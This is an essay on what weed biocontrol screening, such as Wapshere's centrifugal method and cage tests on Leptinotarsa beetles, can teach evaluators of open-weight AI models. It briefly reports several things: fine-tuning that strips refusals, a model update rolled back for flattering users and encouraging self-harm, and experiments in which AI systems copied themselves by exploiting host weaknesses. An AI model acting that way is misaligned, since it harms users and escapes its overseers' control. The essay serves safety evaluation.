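# What pre-release screening of biological control organisms teaches about evaluating open-weight AI models

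## Biocontrol agents and open-weight models: two releases that cannot be recalled

Biological control is the use of one living organism to reduce the numbers of a pest or weed. In its classical form, biologists go to the region an invasive species came from, find an insect, mite or fungus that attacks it there, and release that natural enemy, called a biocontrol agent, in the invaded country. If all goes well, the agent settles, breeds and spreads without further help. Nobody can then gather it up again, so biologists and regulators rely on tests and permits before a release and surveys afterwards.

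The developer of an open-weight AI model faces much the same decision. Once the developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, anyone can download, run and modify the model, and the developer cannot recall the copies. Weed biologists have released agents on purpose since 1863 and have tested them on other plants as well as crops since about 1960, whereas AI developers have had only a few years to work out what to check before they publish. Whether AI developers can learn from the biologists' experience depends largely on how similar the two kinds of release are.

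### How classical biological control works

A plant that reaches a new continent often leaves behind the insects and diseases that attacked it at home, and without them it may spread unchecked. *How Safe Is Weed Biological Control?* (Hinz, Winston and Schwarzländer, 2019) describes classical biological control as reuniting the plant with those enemies.

Hajek, Hurley and colleagues (2016), in *Exotic biological control agents*, set out the usual order of work. Researchers search the pest's native range, carry what they find to a quarantine laboratory, learn to breed it there and clear the colony of parasites and disease. They study how it feeds and mates and how fast it develops at different temperatures. Then they expose it to a range of species that it ought to leave alone, often relatives of the pest or species that share its habitat. Only with a permit in hand do they release it, and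 usually in modest numbers, since the population should grow by itself for as long as it has pests to eat. (Growers who buy predatory insects for a greenhouse practise something else, augmentative control, in which they release enemies repeatedly and do not count on them staying.)

By 2006, practitioners had made 7,094 introductions of 2,677 species of invertebrate biocontrol agents, about 80 percent of them against insect pests and 18 percent against weeds. The agent often failed to establish or only partly controlled the pest.

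Australia's best-known biocontrol success is the defeat of the prickly pear, a group of American cacti. The plant arrived in 1788 and by the 1920s had infested 24 million hectares, according to *Adapting to Climate Change with Opuntia*. Ploughing and chopping spread it further, because broken pieces grew into new plants, and owners abandoned enormous areas. In 1926 Australia introduced the cactus moth, *Cactoblastis cactorum*, from Argentina. The moth lays its eggs in a stick that looks like a cactus spine. *Challenges Inherent in Controlling Prickly Pear Species* describes how the larvae hatch together, break through the tough skin as a group and hollow out the pad until only fibres remain, while disease enters through the wounds. Australians released some 2.2 billion eggs between 1927 and 1931. *Advances and Challenges of Using the Sterile Insect Technique* credits the moth with eliminating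 approximately 25 million hectares of cactus, effectively the whole infestation.

Australia was also a low-risk place to release the moth. Cacti are native only to the Americas, and most of their natural enemies eat nothing else, so the moth had no native Australian plant to move on to. *Global Actions for Managing Cactus Invasions* reports that no cactus agent has harmed other plants outside the Americas in more than a century of use. But an agent's safety depends on where it ends up as well as on what it eats, and within the Americas the same moth threatens native cacti. *Reproductive Biology and Rearing Improvements of Apanteles opuntiarum* traces its path there, from a deliberate release on the Caribbean island of Nevis in 1957 to its discovery in Florida in 1989.

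The cane toad is probably the best-known biocontrol release. Australian sugar growers imported it in the 1930s to eat beetles, and it became a continental pest. It is a poor guide to how well screening works because, according to CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, nobody tested it. CSIRO also notes that the toads cannot reach the beetles, which live higher up on the cane.

### Three eras of testing weed agents

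Hinz and colleagues reviewed every agent deliberately released against weeds up to 2008, 457 species in 1,517 releases. The oldest case began in 1795, when importers released a scale insect that they mistook for a closely related species used to make dye. From 1863, people in India spread it on purpose to control prickly pear. The review divides the history that followed into three eras according to what testers were looking for.

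Until 1960, biologists either did no testing or checked mainly that the agent would not eat crops, and they rarely considered native wild plants. Hajek and colleagues recall that in the related field of releasing insects to control other insects, early practitioners even saw a broad diet as an advantage, because an agent with other food would survive when the pest was scarce.

Between 1961 and 1990, testers increasingly used plants closely related to the target weed to establish the agent's actual host range, the set of species it can feed or develop on. But they typically picked those relatives from the weed's area of origin, so a test could describe an insect's host range quite well and still leave out the plants it would encounter after release.

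From about 1990, testers increasingly included species native to the area of release. Hinz and colleagues link this change to shifting social and economic values and to new laws: Australia's Biological Control Act of 1984, South Africa's Environment Conservation Act of 1989, and the US National Environmental Policy Act of 1970, whose policies agencies put into practice only in the 1990s. Genetic methods also helped by showing more reliably which native plants were the weed's closest relatives. Over the three eras, the share of agents with recorded attacks on other plants roughly halved. Undark (2025) reports that releases also became rarer, with regulators guided largely by risk.

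Screening changed partly because techniques improved, and partly because people came to think that native plants, as well as crops, were worth protecting. The tests then expanded to include them. Anyone who chooses which harms to test an AI model for makes a similar judgment about what to protect, and that judgment could become outdated just as quickly. This is an inference from the biological record, and nobody has shown it for AI.

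### What a provider loses when users download the weights

A language model is stored as a very large file of numbers called weights. During training, a program repeatedly runs the model on text, measures how far its predictions miss, and adjusts the weights slightly. Fine-tuning continues this process for a much shorter time on a smaller set of examples. A law firm might fine-tune a general model on contracts, while someone else might fine-tune it on examples of compliance with dangerous requests and so reverse the training that taught it to refuse them.

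Users of a closed model never hold its weights. They send text to the company's servers and get an answer back, so the company can run separate filter programs on both the question and the answer. It can also check who its customers are, look for patterns of misuse, close accounts, and quickly replace a faulty model. These safeguards all depend on the model running on machines the company controls. A person who downloads an open-weight model runs it on their own machine, so the developer has no account to close and cannot make them accept an update. If the developer supplies a filter with the weights, the user can switch it off.

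*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) illustrates the difference with two OpenAI releases. In April 2025, OpenAI updated its closed model GPT-4o, then restored the previous version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users and encouraged self-harm. It could not do the same with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which users were downloading more than three million times a month.

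The refusals that a developer trains into a model are part of the released weights, but users can remove them. Casper and colleagues note that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable safeguards, and that even fine-tuning for benign purposes can bring out harmful behaviour. They judge that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any safeguard, so tamper-resistant training can at most make removal laborious.

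Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, lists GLM 5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8, all Chinese, among the most capable open-weight models as of September 2026. Hedlin also cites a July estimate by the UK government's AI Security Institute that the leading open models were only four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities. Some open models need specialised hardware, while others run on a personal device.

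### What "irreversible" means in each case

An insect cannot be recalled once its population has established and spread. According to a technical report under the UN's biodiversity convention, the CBD, eradicating widespread invasive species is usually unfeasible and costly. Of the 457 weed agents, 67 also spread to other countries naturally or by accident.

Before that point, a release can sometimes be undone. Many agents die out on their own, and some others can be eradicated if they are detected early. When the cactus moth turned up on two small Mexican islands in 2006 and 2007, the government eradicated it with pheromone traps, sterile insects and the removal of host plants.

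An open-weight model cannot be recalled because other people hold copies. The developer can stop hosting the file, which makes it much harder to find, but has no reliable way to stop people from using and sharing the copies they have. A handful of surviving moths may fail to find mates, whereas one surviving file is enough to restore the model completely. The file also does not drift over time, since copying weights produces no variation, as *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) notes. Unlike an insect, however, a model does nothing until somebody pays for the computing power to run it, and people lose interest in old models when better ones appear.

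Even so, an open-weight model can become more dangerous after its release. *We Have No Plan for Preventing Loss of Control*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of Llama 3 405B, which Meta released in July 2024. Methods that appeared later made it possible to turn it into a model that reasons at length before it answers. Meta could not recall the weights once they were released, and people kept finding ways to get more out of them. A test on release day therefore measures only the capabilities that the methods available at the time can bring out.

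This leaves open the question of whether to release. Hajek and colleagues insist that delaying biocontrol does harm, including heavier pesticide use and continued damage from the invasive species. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues similarly that closing access to AI models without other measures moves the security problem to places that are harder to see and govern.

### Where the two kinds of release differ

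A released insect spreads by breeding, and its range depends on food, climate and how far it can disperse, which biologists can study beforehand. An open model doesn't reproduce by itself but goes wherever people find it useful, and it can reach every country in the same week. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) makes the point that people still control computing resources and so decide which AI programs run and reproduce. That control may not last. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without an explicit prompt, and others in which they did so by exploiting weaknesses in the host computer.

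An insect also has no intentions, and the people who handle it usually don't want it to do harm, so weed biologists don't have to ask what someone might deliberately breed from it. Some users of open models do want to cause harm. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. Evaluators therefore have to ask what a determined person could turn a model into.

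Biocontrol testers also have a guide to choosing tests that AI evaluators lack. An insect that eats one plant species is more likely to eat that plant's close relatives than its distant ones. CSIRO's *Phylogenetics supporting biocontrol research* explains that testers therefore need to know the weed's closest native relatives. An AI model's skills have no known family tree like that of plants. Nobody can yet confidently predict from a model's training data which capabilities will emerge, and Casper and colleagues list this among the field's open problems. This looks like the most serious gap in the comparison, because so much of biocontrol testing depends on knowing which plants to test.

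The two fields also differ in who makes the releases. Hinz and colleagues identify Australia, Hawaii, New Zealand, North America and South Africa as the places most active in weed biocontrol, and in the United States most decisions go through a single federal agency. Open models come from many competing firms. MacCarthy's *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (2026) mentions Moonshot in China and Meta and Reflection AI in the United States. Anyone who modifies one of their models can publish the result as a new release. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) found that safety practices vary widely between developers, with no common standard for when or how to release an advanced model openly.

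### Earlier comparisons between AI and released organisms

Several writers have used biology to describe AI risk. The most developed attempt is an April 2026 paper by the evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's summary, *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, they warn that AI systems capable of Darwinian evolution may soon appear, and that any imperfect control on their reproduction will favour the systems that escape it, much as pesticides favour resistant pests. The philosopher Maarten Boudry replied that they overstate how close this danger is, and made the same argument for a general audience in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026). *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026) comes closest to a screening proposal, because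 it calls for regulators to assess how far an AI deployment can evolve. But it is concerned with self-reproducing systems, and a developer who publishes a weight file faces a different problem.

Geist, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *The Ecology of AI Risk*, derive three risk indicators from mathematical models of populations and ecosystems. Looser ecological comparisons are common. DiscoPosse's *Beware of the AI Cane Toads* (2026) uses the toad as a warning about hasty technical fixes, and a TechRadar headline reads "Experts warn 'evolving AI is like an invasive species'". *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) compares AI to nuclear technology instead, but concedes that fission needs rare materials and complex infrastructure, while models spread cheaply once their weights are released. In that respect, open-weight models are more like a breeding insect than nuclear technology.

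No published work appears to compare the screening of biocontrol agents with the evaluation of open-weight models. Gene drives, which are genetic changes engineered to spread through a wild population, would be another natural comparison, but no published work appears to make that one either. The analogy still has to be tested. Biologists have decades of records of what their screening caught and missed, but a method that worked on weevils may not work on AI models.

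## Choosing what to test: related species and related capabilities

Weed biologists cannot test an insect on every plant species in a country. Australia has more than 800 native species of acacia, and testing each species requires healthy plants, insects at the right stage of life and enough repeats to trust the result. *Compiling a Plant List*, a guide for practitioners, explains that the challenge is to keep the list short. A programme typically tests a few dozen species and uses the results to draw conclusions about thousands of untested ones.

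### Wapshere's rings

Most programmes choose those species by the centrifugal phylogenetic method, which A. J. Wapshere published in 1974. A phylogeny is an evolutionary family tree, and "centrifugal" means moving outward from the centre. Testers start with the target weed's closest relatives and work outward to more distantly related plants. They can take these successive groups from botanical classification, which places species in genera, genera in tribes, tribes in families and families in orders.

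The *TAG-BCAW Manual* (2025) from APHIS, the branch of the US Department of Agriculture that issues release permits, sets out a version with seven categories. Applicants start with genetic varieties of the weed, then move to other species in its genus, other genera in its family and other families in its order. They also include threatened and endangered members of the weed's family, plants from other orders that resemble the weed in form or chemistry, and any plant the agent or its close relatives are known to feed on.

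In *Selecting plants*, Forno and Heard work through the rings for *Mimosa pigra*, a thorny shrub that has invaded northern Australia. The innermost ring was empty because the weed has no distinct varieties there. The weed's genus supplied only two species, both introduced weeds. Few people would mind if an insect ate those, but testing them shows whether the insect eats only one species or any mimosa. Forno and Heard took at least one species from each of the six other genera in the weed's tribe. They included every species of *Neptunia* because collectors in Mexico had occasionally found one candidate moth on a *Neptunia* plant and several other candidate insects had shown some interest in the genus.

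The acacias belong to a neighbouring tribe. Forno and Heard gave low priority to groups that grow far from anywhere the weed could spread, then sampled the rest roughly in proportion to the size of each group. That cut more than 800 species to 20. In the next most closely related families, they preferred to test one species from each of many genera rather than several species from a few.

Testers usually start with the plants most at risk, the weed's closest relatives. *The plants being tested* points out that if the insect eats these freely, testers can reject it early and save the cost of testing more distant relatives. If the insect refuses the close relatives, testers move on to more distant plants and continue, according to the glossary entry *centrifugal phylogenetic approach*, "until specificity is established". Once they have found the limit of the insect's diet, they assume that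 it would also refuse plants less closely related to the weed.

The list of test plants can change during testing. If an insect accepts a plant, Forno and Heard advise testers to add that plant's relatives. If they find that the insect needs thick stems, testers may replace thin-stemmed species with more suitable ones.

Lists also tend to include "safeguard" species, which are crops or pasture plants that grow near the weed but are not closely related to it. Forno and Heard prefer no more than ten of these and say openly that their purpose is to calm the fears of farmers, conservationists and bureaucrats.

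### Why relatives are a good guide

Plants defend themselves with chemicals, and related plants tend to inherit similar ones. *Should arthropod parasitoids and predators be subject to host range testing* (Van Driesche and Hoddle, 1997) gives the example of mustard oils, which are characteristic of the cabbage family but not of the rose family. A specialised insect often tolerates its host's defensive chemicals and may even use them to identify its food, so it may not recognise a plant that lacks them as something to eat.

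Most specialist plant-eaters have kept to the same kinds of host for millions of years, according to *Phylogenetics informs host range testing for Acacia auriculiformis in Florida* (2025). This stability justifies the stopping rule. When an insect refuses several members of a plant family, testers assume it would refuse the others too, because they share the same chemistry and form.

APHIS gives another reason to trust an insect's refusal of a plant. An insect finds and accepts a plant through a series of steps, each triggered by a particular physical or chemical stimulus. Its inherited behaviour prevents it from skipping a step just because it is hungry.

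### Briese's revision

Botanical names don't always reflect ancestry. A named group may leave out some of its members' closest relatives, or combine species that descend from different ancestors. Testers who rely on the names can therefore put a plant in the wrong ring.

Briese and Walker (2002), in *A new perspective on the selection of test plants*, proposed choosing plants by their position on the evolutionary tree instead. Testers would pick representatives from each branch, favouring species that share the weed's range and have a similar ecology, because those face the greatest risk. Briese and Walker tried this on a South American leaf beetle, a candidate for controlling blue heliotrope in Australia. The beetle's choices closely matched how related each plant was to the weed. Plants listed only for their economic or conservation value added no information, and Briese and Walker recommended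 leaving them out. Australia approved the beetle in July 2001.

Their reasoning is that an insect that has already refused most of the weed's near relatives should be expected to refuse an unrelated crop. In *Translating host-specificity test results into the real world*, Briese (2005) later argued more broadly for updating Wapshere's method with newer knowledge of plant relationships and insect behaviour.

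Briese's revision has been only partly adopted. APHIS describes Briese's approach as "more advanced" but still presents Wapshere's as the usual strategy. Testers also still include safeguard crops, probably for a reason that Briese's argument doesn't address. A farmer may want to see the insect refuse a particular crop, however distantly that crop is related to the target weed.

### A worked list: earleaf acacia in Florida

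Earleaf acacia (*Acacia auriculiformis*) is a tree from Australia, New Guinea and nearby islands that crowds out native plants in Florida, including the Everglades. One group of researchers drew up a centrifugal list for it, which US reviewers considered in 2019. *Phylogenetics informs host range testing* reports how a second group later used DNA to build a list.

They sequenced part of one gene in 98 species of the legume family, to which the weed belongs, and downloaded 28 more sequences. From these they built an evolutionary tree and measured each plant's patristic distance from the weed, which is the total length of the branches connecting the two on the tree. Longer branches mean more genetic change. The closest Florida natives were about 0.014 from the weed. Species in the large branch that includes peas and beans were at least 0.056 away, except for one that the tree seemed to misplace.

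| Group of legumes | Species proposed | Distance from the weed | Also on the earlier list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mimosoids, the weed's own branch | 15 | From about 0.014 | 9 |
| Caesalpinioids | 9 | Overlaps with the mimosoids | 7 |
| Papilionoids (peas and beans), commercial species | 9 | 0.066 or more | 9 |
| Other papilionoids, held in reserve | 30 | 0.066 or more | 23 |

The first three groups make up an initial list of 33 species. Researchers would test the other 30 only if regulators asked for them.

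The two lists overlap heavily, but the DNA list added five Florida natives that are close relatives of the weed. The earlier list probably left them out because they are neither threatened nor endangered, even though they were among the plants most likely to reveal the insect's diet. The tree also showed that some caesalpinioids are closer to the weed than some members of its own branch, which a tester choosing plants by name would have missed.

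The new list also has weaknesses. The gene changes slowly, so it works well for comparing distant groups but makes close relatives hard to tell apart. The analysis put one wild bean on the wrong branch, and the researchers recommend collecting and sequencing a new sample. They also left out the nearest papilionoid, at 0.056, because it grows in Puerto Rico and the Virgin Islands, which have no earleaf acacia and which they thought an agent was unlikely to reach by itself. The cactus moth's path from Nevis to Florida is a reason to be cautious about such assumptions.

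### How well distance predicts diet

Wheeler and Madeira (2017), in *Phylogeny within the Anacardiaceae predicts host range of potential biological control agents*, checked the principle against past results. They took 17 insects that researchers had tested against Brazilian peppertree, a member of the cashew family, and compared each insect's performance on other plants with its performance on the weed. They then fitted a curve:

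y = b₀ · e^(−b₁x)

Here y is the insect's survival, growth or egg-laying on a plant, as a percentage of its value on the weed, and x is the logarithm of one plus the plant's distance from the weed. b₁ sets how steeply performance falls as plants become less related to the weed. The curve is steep for a specialist and nearly flat for an insect that eats anything in the family.

Only three of the 17 had diets that clearly followed how closely plants were related: a sawfly, a thrips and a gall-forming psyllid. US reviewers had recommended only those three for release. The other 14 fed widely across the cashew family, which includes mango and pistachio.

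The match between the two groups of three is partly circular, because the reviewers recommended those insects for their narrow diets. But Wapshere's method doesn't require every candidate's diet to follow plant relatedness. An insect that eats the whole plant family fails in the first rings, and if an insect passes those, relatedness is usually a good guide to the rest of its diet.

The dangerous exception would be an insect that ignores the weed's near relatives but accepts a distant plant with the right chemistry. Unrelated plants sometimes evolve similar chemicals. *Phylogenetics informs host range testing* cites an insect, approved for use against Old World climbing fern, whose egg-laying matched plants' scent more closely than their ancestry. APHIS therefore asks for tests on chemically similar plants from other orders. It also warns that the centrifugal approach may not suit every organism,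 particularly fungi that can live on dead material as well as living plants.

### Agents that eat insects

Relatedness is a weaker guide when the control agent eats insects. Van Driesche and Hoddle observe that predators seldom specialise more narrowly than a family of prey. Many eat any prey of the right size that lives in the right place.

Parasitoids, whose young develop in or on another insect and kill it, are choosier, but some choose their hosts by habitat. Certain parasitoids attack up to 40 species of leaf-mining moth from several families, as long as the caterpillars are tunnelling on the underside of a leaf of the right kind of plant. If such a parasitoid refused a few moths from one family, a tester could not safely rule out other moths as hosts, because the result might depend on which leaves the moths were in.

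Van Driesche and Hoddle therefore recommend testing a mix of relatives of the pest, species that share its habitat, insects that other programmes have released to control weeds, and species of special value, such as endangered butterflies or New Zealand's giant flightless weta. They think that records of where an agent lives in its native range may be as useful as formal laboratory tests. Testers can cover fewer insect species than plant species, because a colony of insects takes far more labour to maintain than a collection of potted plants.

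Researchers in New Zealand later developed a tool for this problem, PRONTI (Priority Ranking of Non-Target Invertebrates). It uses ecological information as well as relatedness to score the species that an agent might encounter and rank them for testing.

### A centrifugal list for an AI model

AI developers usually decide what to test by listing the harms they fear, much as the early crop tests started from the plants people wanted to protect. They test whether a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a chemical or biological weapon, whether it can manipulate people, and whether it might escape human control.

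A centrifugal list would start from what the developer trained the model to do well. If that was mainly repairing software faults, the first ring might contain finding faults in unfamiliar code. The rings beyond it would be, in order, judging which faults an attacker could use, writing the code to exploit them, and breaking into a whole network. An evaluator who worked outward in this way might find a dangerous skill that nobody had listed as a concern.

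Field biologists can establish the centre for an insect by watching what it eats, but a model's developer may be the only one who knows what the model was trained on, since weights can be published without the training data. Users can also move the centre by fine-tuning the model.

The order of the rings in the software example is also only a guess. Botanists can check such a guess against DNA, but evaluators have no comparable measure of how closely two skills are related. Correlations between test scores or experiments on how training in one skill affects another might provide one.

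### Do test scores reveal related skills?

A benchmark is a standard set of test questions. If the models that do well on one benchmark also do well on another, the two benchmarks may depend on the same underlying ability.

*EuraGovExam* (2026), a benchmark made from civil service exams, shows how to turn such correlations into distances. For every pair of tasks, its creators calculated the correlation r between models' scores. Each task then had a profile, namely its row of correlations with all the tasks. They defined the distance between two tasks, t and t′, as the ordinary straight-line distance between their profiles:

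d(t, t′) = √ Σᵤ [r(t, u) − r(t′, u)]²

The sum runs over every task u. A clustering program then joined the nearest tasks into groups, and those groups into larger ones.

This kind of program will draw a tree from any table of distances, whether or not the items have a common ancestor, so the diagram's close resemblance to an evolutionary tree is misleading.

A more practical difficulty is that models' scores on most measured skills are correlated. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) applied factor analysis, which looks for a few hidden variables that could explain a pattern of scores, to 156 language models and 10 widely used benchmarks. A single factor accounted for 75 percent of the variation. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes two earlier studies that found average correlations between benchmarks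 of 0.56 and 0.73. If nearly every skill is closely related to every other, they fall into a single ring, and the evaluator has no reason to test one before another.

Model size probably explains part of this closeness. In one of the earlier studies, by Burnell and colleagues, the most important factor correlated at 0.70 with the logarithm of the number of weights in a model. Larger models are better at most things, so scores can rise together even when the skills have little else in common. Correlations across many models also describe how models differ from each other, but someone deciding whether to release a particular model needs to know what that model can do.

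Researchers also disagree on how many underlying abilities there are. Burnell and colleagues found three, and *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) presents a solution with eight. The answer depends on which benchmarks and models they include, just as the measured genetic distance between two plants depends on which stretch of DNA a biologist sequences. But a biologist who sequences another gene expects roughly the same evolutionary tree because the plants have only one history, whereas an evaluator who switches benchmarks has no such reason to expect the same map of abilities.

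*From Benchmarks to Skills* also gives a reason to distrust intuition about which skills are closely related. Sorting texts into known categories and grouping them without preset categories depended on different factors, even though the tasks seem similar. Other tasks with quite different purposes shared a factor. The rings in the software example could be wrong in the same way.

### Does training in one skill raise others?

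Training experiments address the question more directly, because researchers change one model and observe what else changes. Most recent ones use reinforcement learning, in which a program gives the model problems, checks its answers and adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely.

*When Domains Interact* (2026) reports on Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open-weight model that researchers trained on four subjects, one at a time. Its score on a mathematics test rose by about 20 percentage points whichever subject they used, but its logic and puzzle skills improved mainly when they trained it on logic and puzzles. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) similarly found that training in other subjects improved performance in mathematics, code and science but did little for logic, simulation and work with tables.

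*Revisiting Reinforcement Learning* offers the explanation that models' initial training includes a great deal of mathematics, code and science, so later practice of almost any kind can bring that knowledge out. If this is right, the dangerous skills most likely to improve unexpectedly are those covered heavily in the initial training data. Hacking would be an obvious candidate because it draws heavily on code. But the same experiments showed much smaller gains on the harder mathematics and coding tests, so the effect may be weaker for the difficult tasks that matter most for safety.

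Other results are harder to fit into a pattern. In *REASONING GYM* (2025), training on games raised algebra scores by 21.8 percent, although the model did poorly at the games themselves. *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) found that training on mathematics improved puzzle-solving but often made coding worse. It also found that training on code improved performance on most other tasks for a model that already followed instructions, but had more mixed effects on a raw version. The raw version had apparently picked up a rigid style of answering that made its answers hard to extract on other tests, so some of what looked like lost skill may have been a formatting problem.

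The finding that mathematics helps with puzzles also seems to conflict with *When Domains Interact*, where training on other subjects hardly affected puzzle skills. The experiments used different tests and training, and their disagreement suggests that the relationship between two skills may not be fixed.

The effect of training one skill on another can depend on direction, so it isn't really a distance. Logic training can raise mathematical performance while mathematics training does little for logic, whereas two plants are equally far apart whichever one a botanist measures from. Training in one skill can also make another worse, as with mathematics and coding, which has no equivalent on a family tree.

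A table would suit these results better than a set of rings. Each row would be a kind of training, each column a skill, and each cell would record how much the training raised or lowered the skill. Evaluators could look up a model's training in the table and start by testing the skills it most likely improved. The experiments so far could fill in some cells for mathematics, code, science, logic and puzzles, but they didn't measure cyberattack or weapons skills. Results from small models also may not hold for much larger ones.

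### The stopping rule without common descent

The main objection to a centrifugal list for AI is that skills are not related by common descent. Testers who use Wapshere's method can stop once an insect refuses one ring of related plants. Because plants inherit their chemistry and insects their food preferences, the testers have a causal reason to expect the insect to refuse the next, more distantly related ring. No comparable cause connects a model's failure at one task to its failure at another.

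One possible reply is that ancestry is useful only because it usually predicts a plant's scent, chemistry and form, which are what an insect responds to. For the climbing fern, scent was a better guide than ancestry. Evaluators could likewise set descent aside and ask which component abilities a dangerous task requires. Breaking into a network, for instance, requires reading unfamiliar code, using software tools and keeping to a plan over many steps. A model that had recently improved at all three would be worth testing on the whole task, even if its developer had never trained it to attack anything.

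This reply helps evaluators decide what to add to a test list, but not when to stop adding. In the games experiment, an evaluator who started from the model's training would have tested it on games, seen a poor result, perhaps concluded that the training had done little, and missed the improvement in algebra. Such jumps are uncommon enough with plants that testers treat them as exceptions, but nobody yet knows how common they are with models.

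The stopping rule therefore seems to work for AI models only when the first few tests reveal a serious danger. Evaluators can then stop and advise against release, much as weed biologists reject an insect that eats the weed's nearest relatives. If the model passes those tests, evaluators have learned little about the skills they left out. For the same reason, they should not follow Briese in dropping the safeguard species. Biologists can omit an unrelated crop because they can predict the result from the family tree, but evaluators have no such tree for predicting whether a model can help to make a weapon. They have to test for the feared harms directly and use the outward search to extend that list.

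Some of the practices used with Wapshere's method don't depend on common descent. Forno and Heard advise adding the relatives of any plant that the insect accepts to the test list. The equivalent for an AI model would be to test more thoroughly for abilities related to any unexpected one. APHIS expects applicants to explain why they chose each group of species and what the results will allow them to infer about species they didn't test. An AI developer could publish the same kind of explanation with its list of benchmarks, so that outsiders could see where the inferences were weak.

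Models, unlike skills, can descend from one another. Developers build many open-weight models by modifying an earlier one, and often say which. Weed biologists also use ancestry this way, testing plants that a control agent's relatives eat. When Forno and Heard learned that a relative of one candidate moth attacked *Leucaena*, a genus of small trees, they added more *Leucaena* species to the test list. Evaluators could similarly start by testing for every dangerous ability that anyone has found in a model's predecessors or in other models built from the same weights. They could infer much less from finding no dangerous abilities in those related models. Van Driesche and Hoddle warn that even species in the same genus are likely to differ significantly in what they attack, and a few weeks of further training can also make related models differ in what they can do.

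## Running the tests: what an organism or a model can do, and what it normally does

Once biologists have a list of plants to test, they have to decide how to present them to the insect. The method matters because a beetle that strips a plant in a small cage may ignore it in a field. *Silverleaf nightshade biological control* (Heap, 2018) defines an insect's fundamental host range as every plant it is physiologically able to use. Its realised host range is the set of plants it uses in the field, which may be much smaller. AI evaluators face a similar gap between a model's capability, meaning what it can do when pushed, and its propensity, meaning what it tends to do in ordinary use.

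Heap describes how an Australian team tested *Leptinotarsa texana*, a leaf beetle from the southern United States. Its target, silverleaf nightshade, infests more than a million hectares of Australia and belongs to the same genus, *Solanum*, as eggplant, potato and tomato. South Africa had tested the beetle and cleared it for release in 1992, but Australia decided not to approve it.

### No-choice tests

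In a no-choice test, the insect gets one plant species and must eat it or starve. The Australian team put newly hatched larvae on a single potted plant and closed a gauze sleeve around it. Two or three times a week they estimated how much of the leaf area the larvae had eaten, and after six weeks they counted the adults.

Whenever the researchers tested other plants, they also put larvae on silverleaf nightshade as a control. Sands and Van Driesche explain in *Host Range Testing Techniques for Parasitoids and Predators* that such controls are essential because unhealthy insects may fail to attack anything, and a tester without a control could mistake this for evidence that the other species is safe.

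The team counted adults because feeding alone doesn't show that a plant can support a population. Larvae ate more than a tenth of the leaves of one native species, *Solanum nummularium*, but none reached adulthood. The share that became adults was 64 percent on silverleaf nightshade, 73 percent on eggplant and 70 percent on a potato variety called Nadine. The beetle completed its development on 15 native Australian species, but on none of the four tomato varieties.

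Testers can also run a no-choice test on adults and count the eggs they lay. Paynter, McGrath and colleagues (2024) did this in *Predicting the field host-range of Leptinotarsa undecimlineata* with a related beetle, a candidate for controlling turkey berry in Vanuatu. The adults fed and laid eggs on eggplant, and young larvae could grow to adulthood on it.

No-choice tests usually overstate the danger. In the wild, a female finds a plant by its smell and appearance before she lays eggs on it, and a tester who puts larvae directly on a leaf skips that step. This bias makes a refusal more convincing evidence that the plant is safe. If healthy larvae with nothing else to eat starve on a plant, they are unlikely to damage it in the field.

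But that conclusion applies only to the plants tested in the cage. South African researchers had tested potato and found no attack, whereas the Australians reared adults on five of eight potato varieties. Heap suggests that the susceptible varieties may not have been available when the South Africans ran their tests, and recommends that future testers sample all the major breeding lines of a crop.

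### Choice tests

In a choice test, the insect can move between plants, usually including the target weed. The Australians arranged one silverleaf nightshade and ten native species in a circle inside a tent three metres square, released eight pairs of adult beetles in the middle, and counted eggs for eight weeks. The results differed from those of the no-choice test.

| Plant | Larvae that became adults, no-choice test | Eggs laid in the large tent |
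|---|---|---|
| Silverleaf nightshade (target) | 64% | 179 |
| *Solanum petrophilum* | 55% | 269 |
| *Solanum aridicola* | 10% | 22 |
| *Solanum ferocissimum* | 89% | 0 |
| *Solanum brownii* | 83% | 0 |

*S. ferocissimum* was an excellent food for larvae, but no female laid eggs on it, so the beetles' behaviour might protect it in the field. Females laid more eggs on *S. petrophilum* than on the weed, so it had no such protection. With so few plants in the tent, some of these differences could be due to chance.

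Cage size can change the outcome. In *Interpreting Ambiguous Results of Host-Specificity Tests in Biological Control of Weeds*, Olckers, Zimmermann and Hoffmann (1995) found that choice tests in small cages were inconclusive for *L. texana* and its relative *L. defecta*. In walk-in cages, both beetles strongly preferred to lay their eggs on the weed. Sands and Van Driesche suggest that insects in a small cage encounter the wrong species more often. They also note that glare from white fabric can disrupt mating, and that traces of a host's scent on a used cage can lead an insect to accept a species it would otherwise refuse.

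Small cages therefore tend to overstate the danger, but a choice test can understate it. An insect may ignore a plant while its preferred weed is present but eat it once the weed is gone. Testers sometimes leave the weed out for this reason, as the Australians did in a separate set of small cages.

### How South Africa interpreted the eggplant results

The South African researchers had found that both *Leptinotarsa* species could develop on eggplant and on five native *Solanum* species, with no consistent loss of fitness. The eggplant finding delayed permission to release the beetles, and the decision came about seven years after the first tests.

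Olckers and Hulley (1994), in *Resolving Ambiguous Results of Host-Specificity Tests*, explain why South Africa finally cleared the beetles. Neither species attacks eggplant in its native North America. Many South African insects already fed on eggplant but did little damage compared with the crop's main pests. Farmers also rotated the crop and sprayed it heavily, which should keep the beetles out.

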